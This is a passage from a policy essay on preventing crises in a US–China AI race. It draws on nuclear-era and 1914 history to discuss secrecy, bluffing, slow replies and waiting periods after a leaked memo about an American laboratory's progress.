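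Silence can help avert a race or an attack before a rival suspects anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, so no race followed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that China might not attack an American AI project because secrecy kept it from knowing enough. Once a memo has leaked, secrecy no longer has this advantage.

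Some governments deceive their rivals by claiming too much. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans would give up the race, but the US Air Force was already predicting a large Soviet force, and the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961, when they discovered that they had overestimated the Soviet force, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. A company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could frighten a foreign government in the same way, whatever the company's own government later says over a hotline.

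Bluffing also makes it harder for honest governments to be believed. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warning was true, but Fearon reports that it had little effect. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because that would have made Germany look like the aggressor, and he pretended to support British proposals for mediation. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

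A slow reply could do the same damage in the invented case. Washington's answer at hour 22 leaves Beijing two hours to translate it, brief the leader and find experts to assess it. If the laboratory had needed another day to check, the leader would have dropped the limits before the answer arrived. Washington could reduce this risk by also saying in its confirmation at hour 8 when it would answer. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* recommends practising costly signals in exercises with competitors as well as allies. Such exercises would also show both governments how long their own officials take to handle a message.

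Beijing could benefit from deciding in advance to keep all its limits in place for, say, ten days after such a report. The Russian officers who saw the Norwegian rocket in 1995 had only minutes, but an AI race moves more slowly than a missile. Even if the memo is true and the American laboratory works twice as fast as its Chinese competitors, waiting ten days adds only about ten days to the gap. The exception would be evidence that someone was already using the system for an attack, in which case Beijing could ask about that specific incident.
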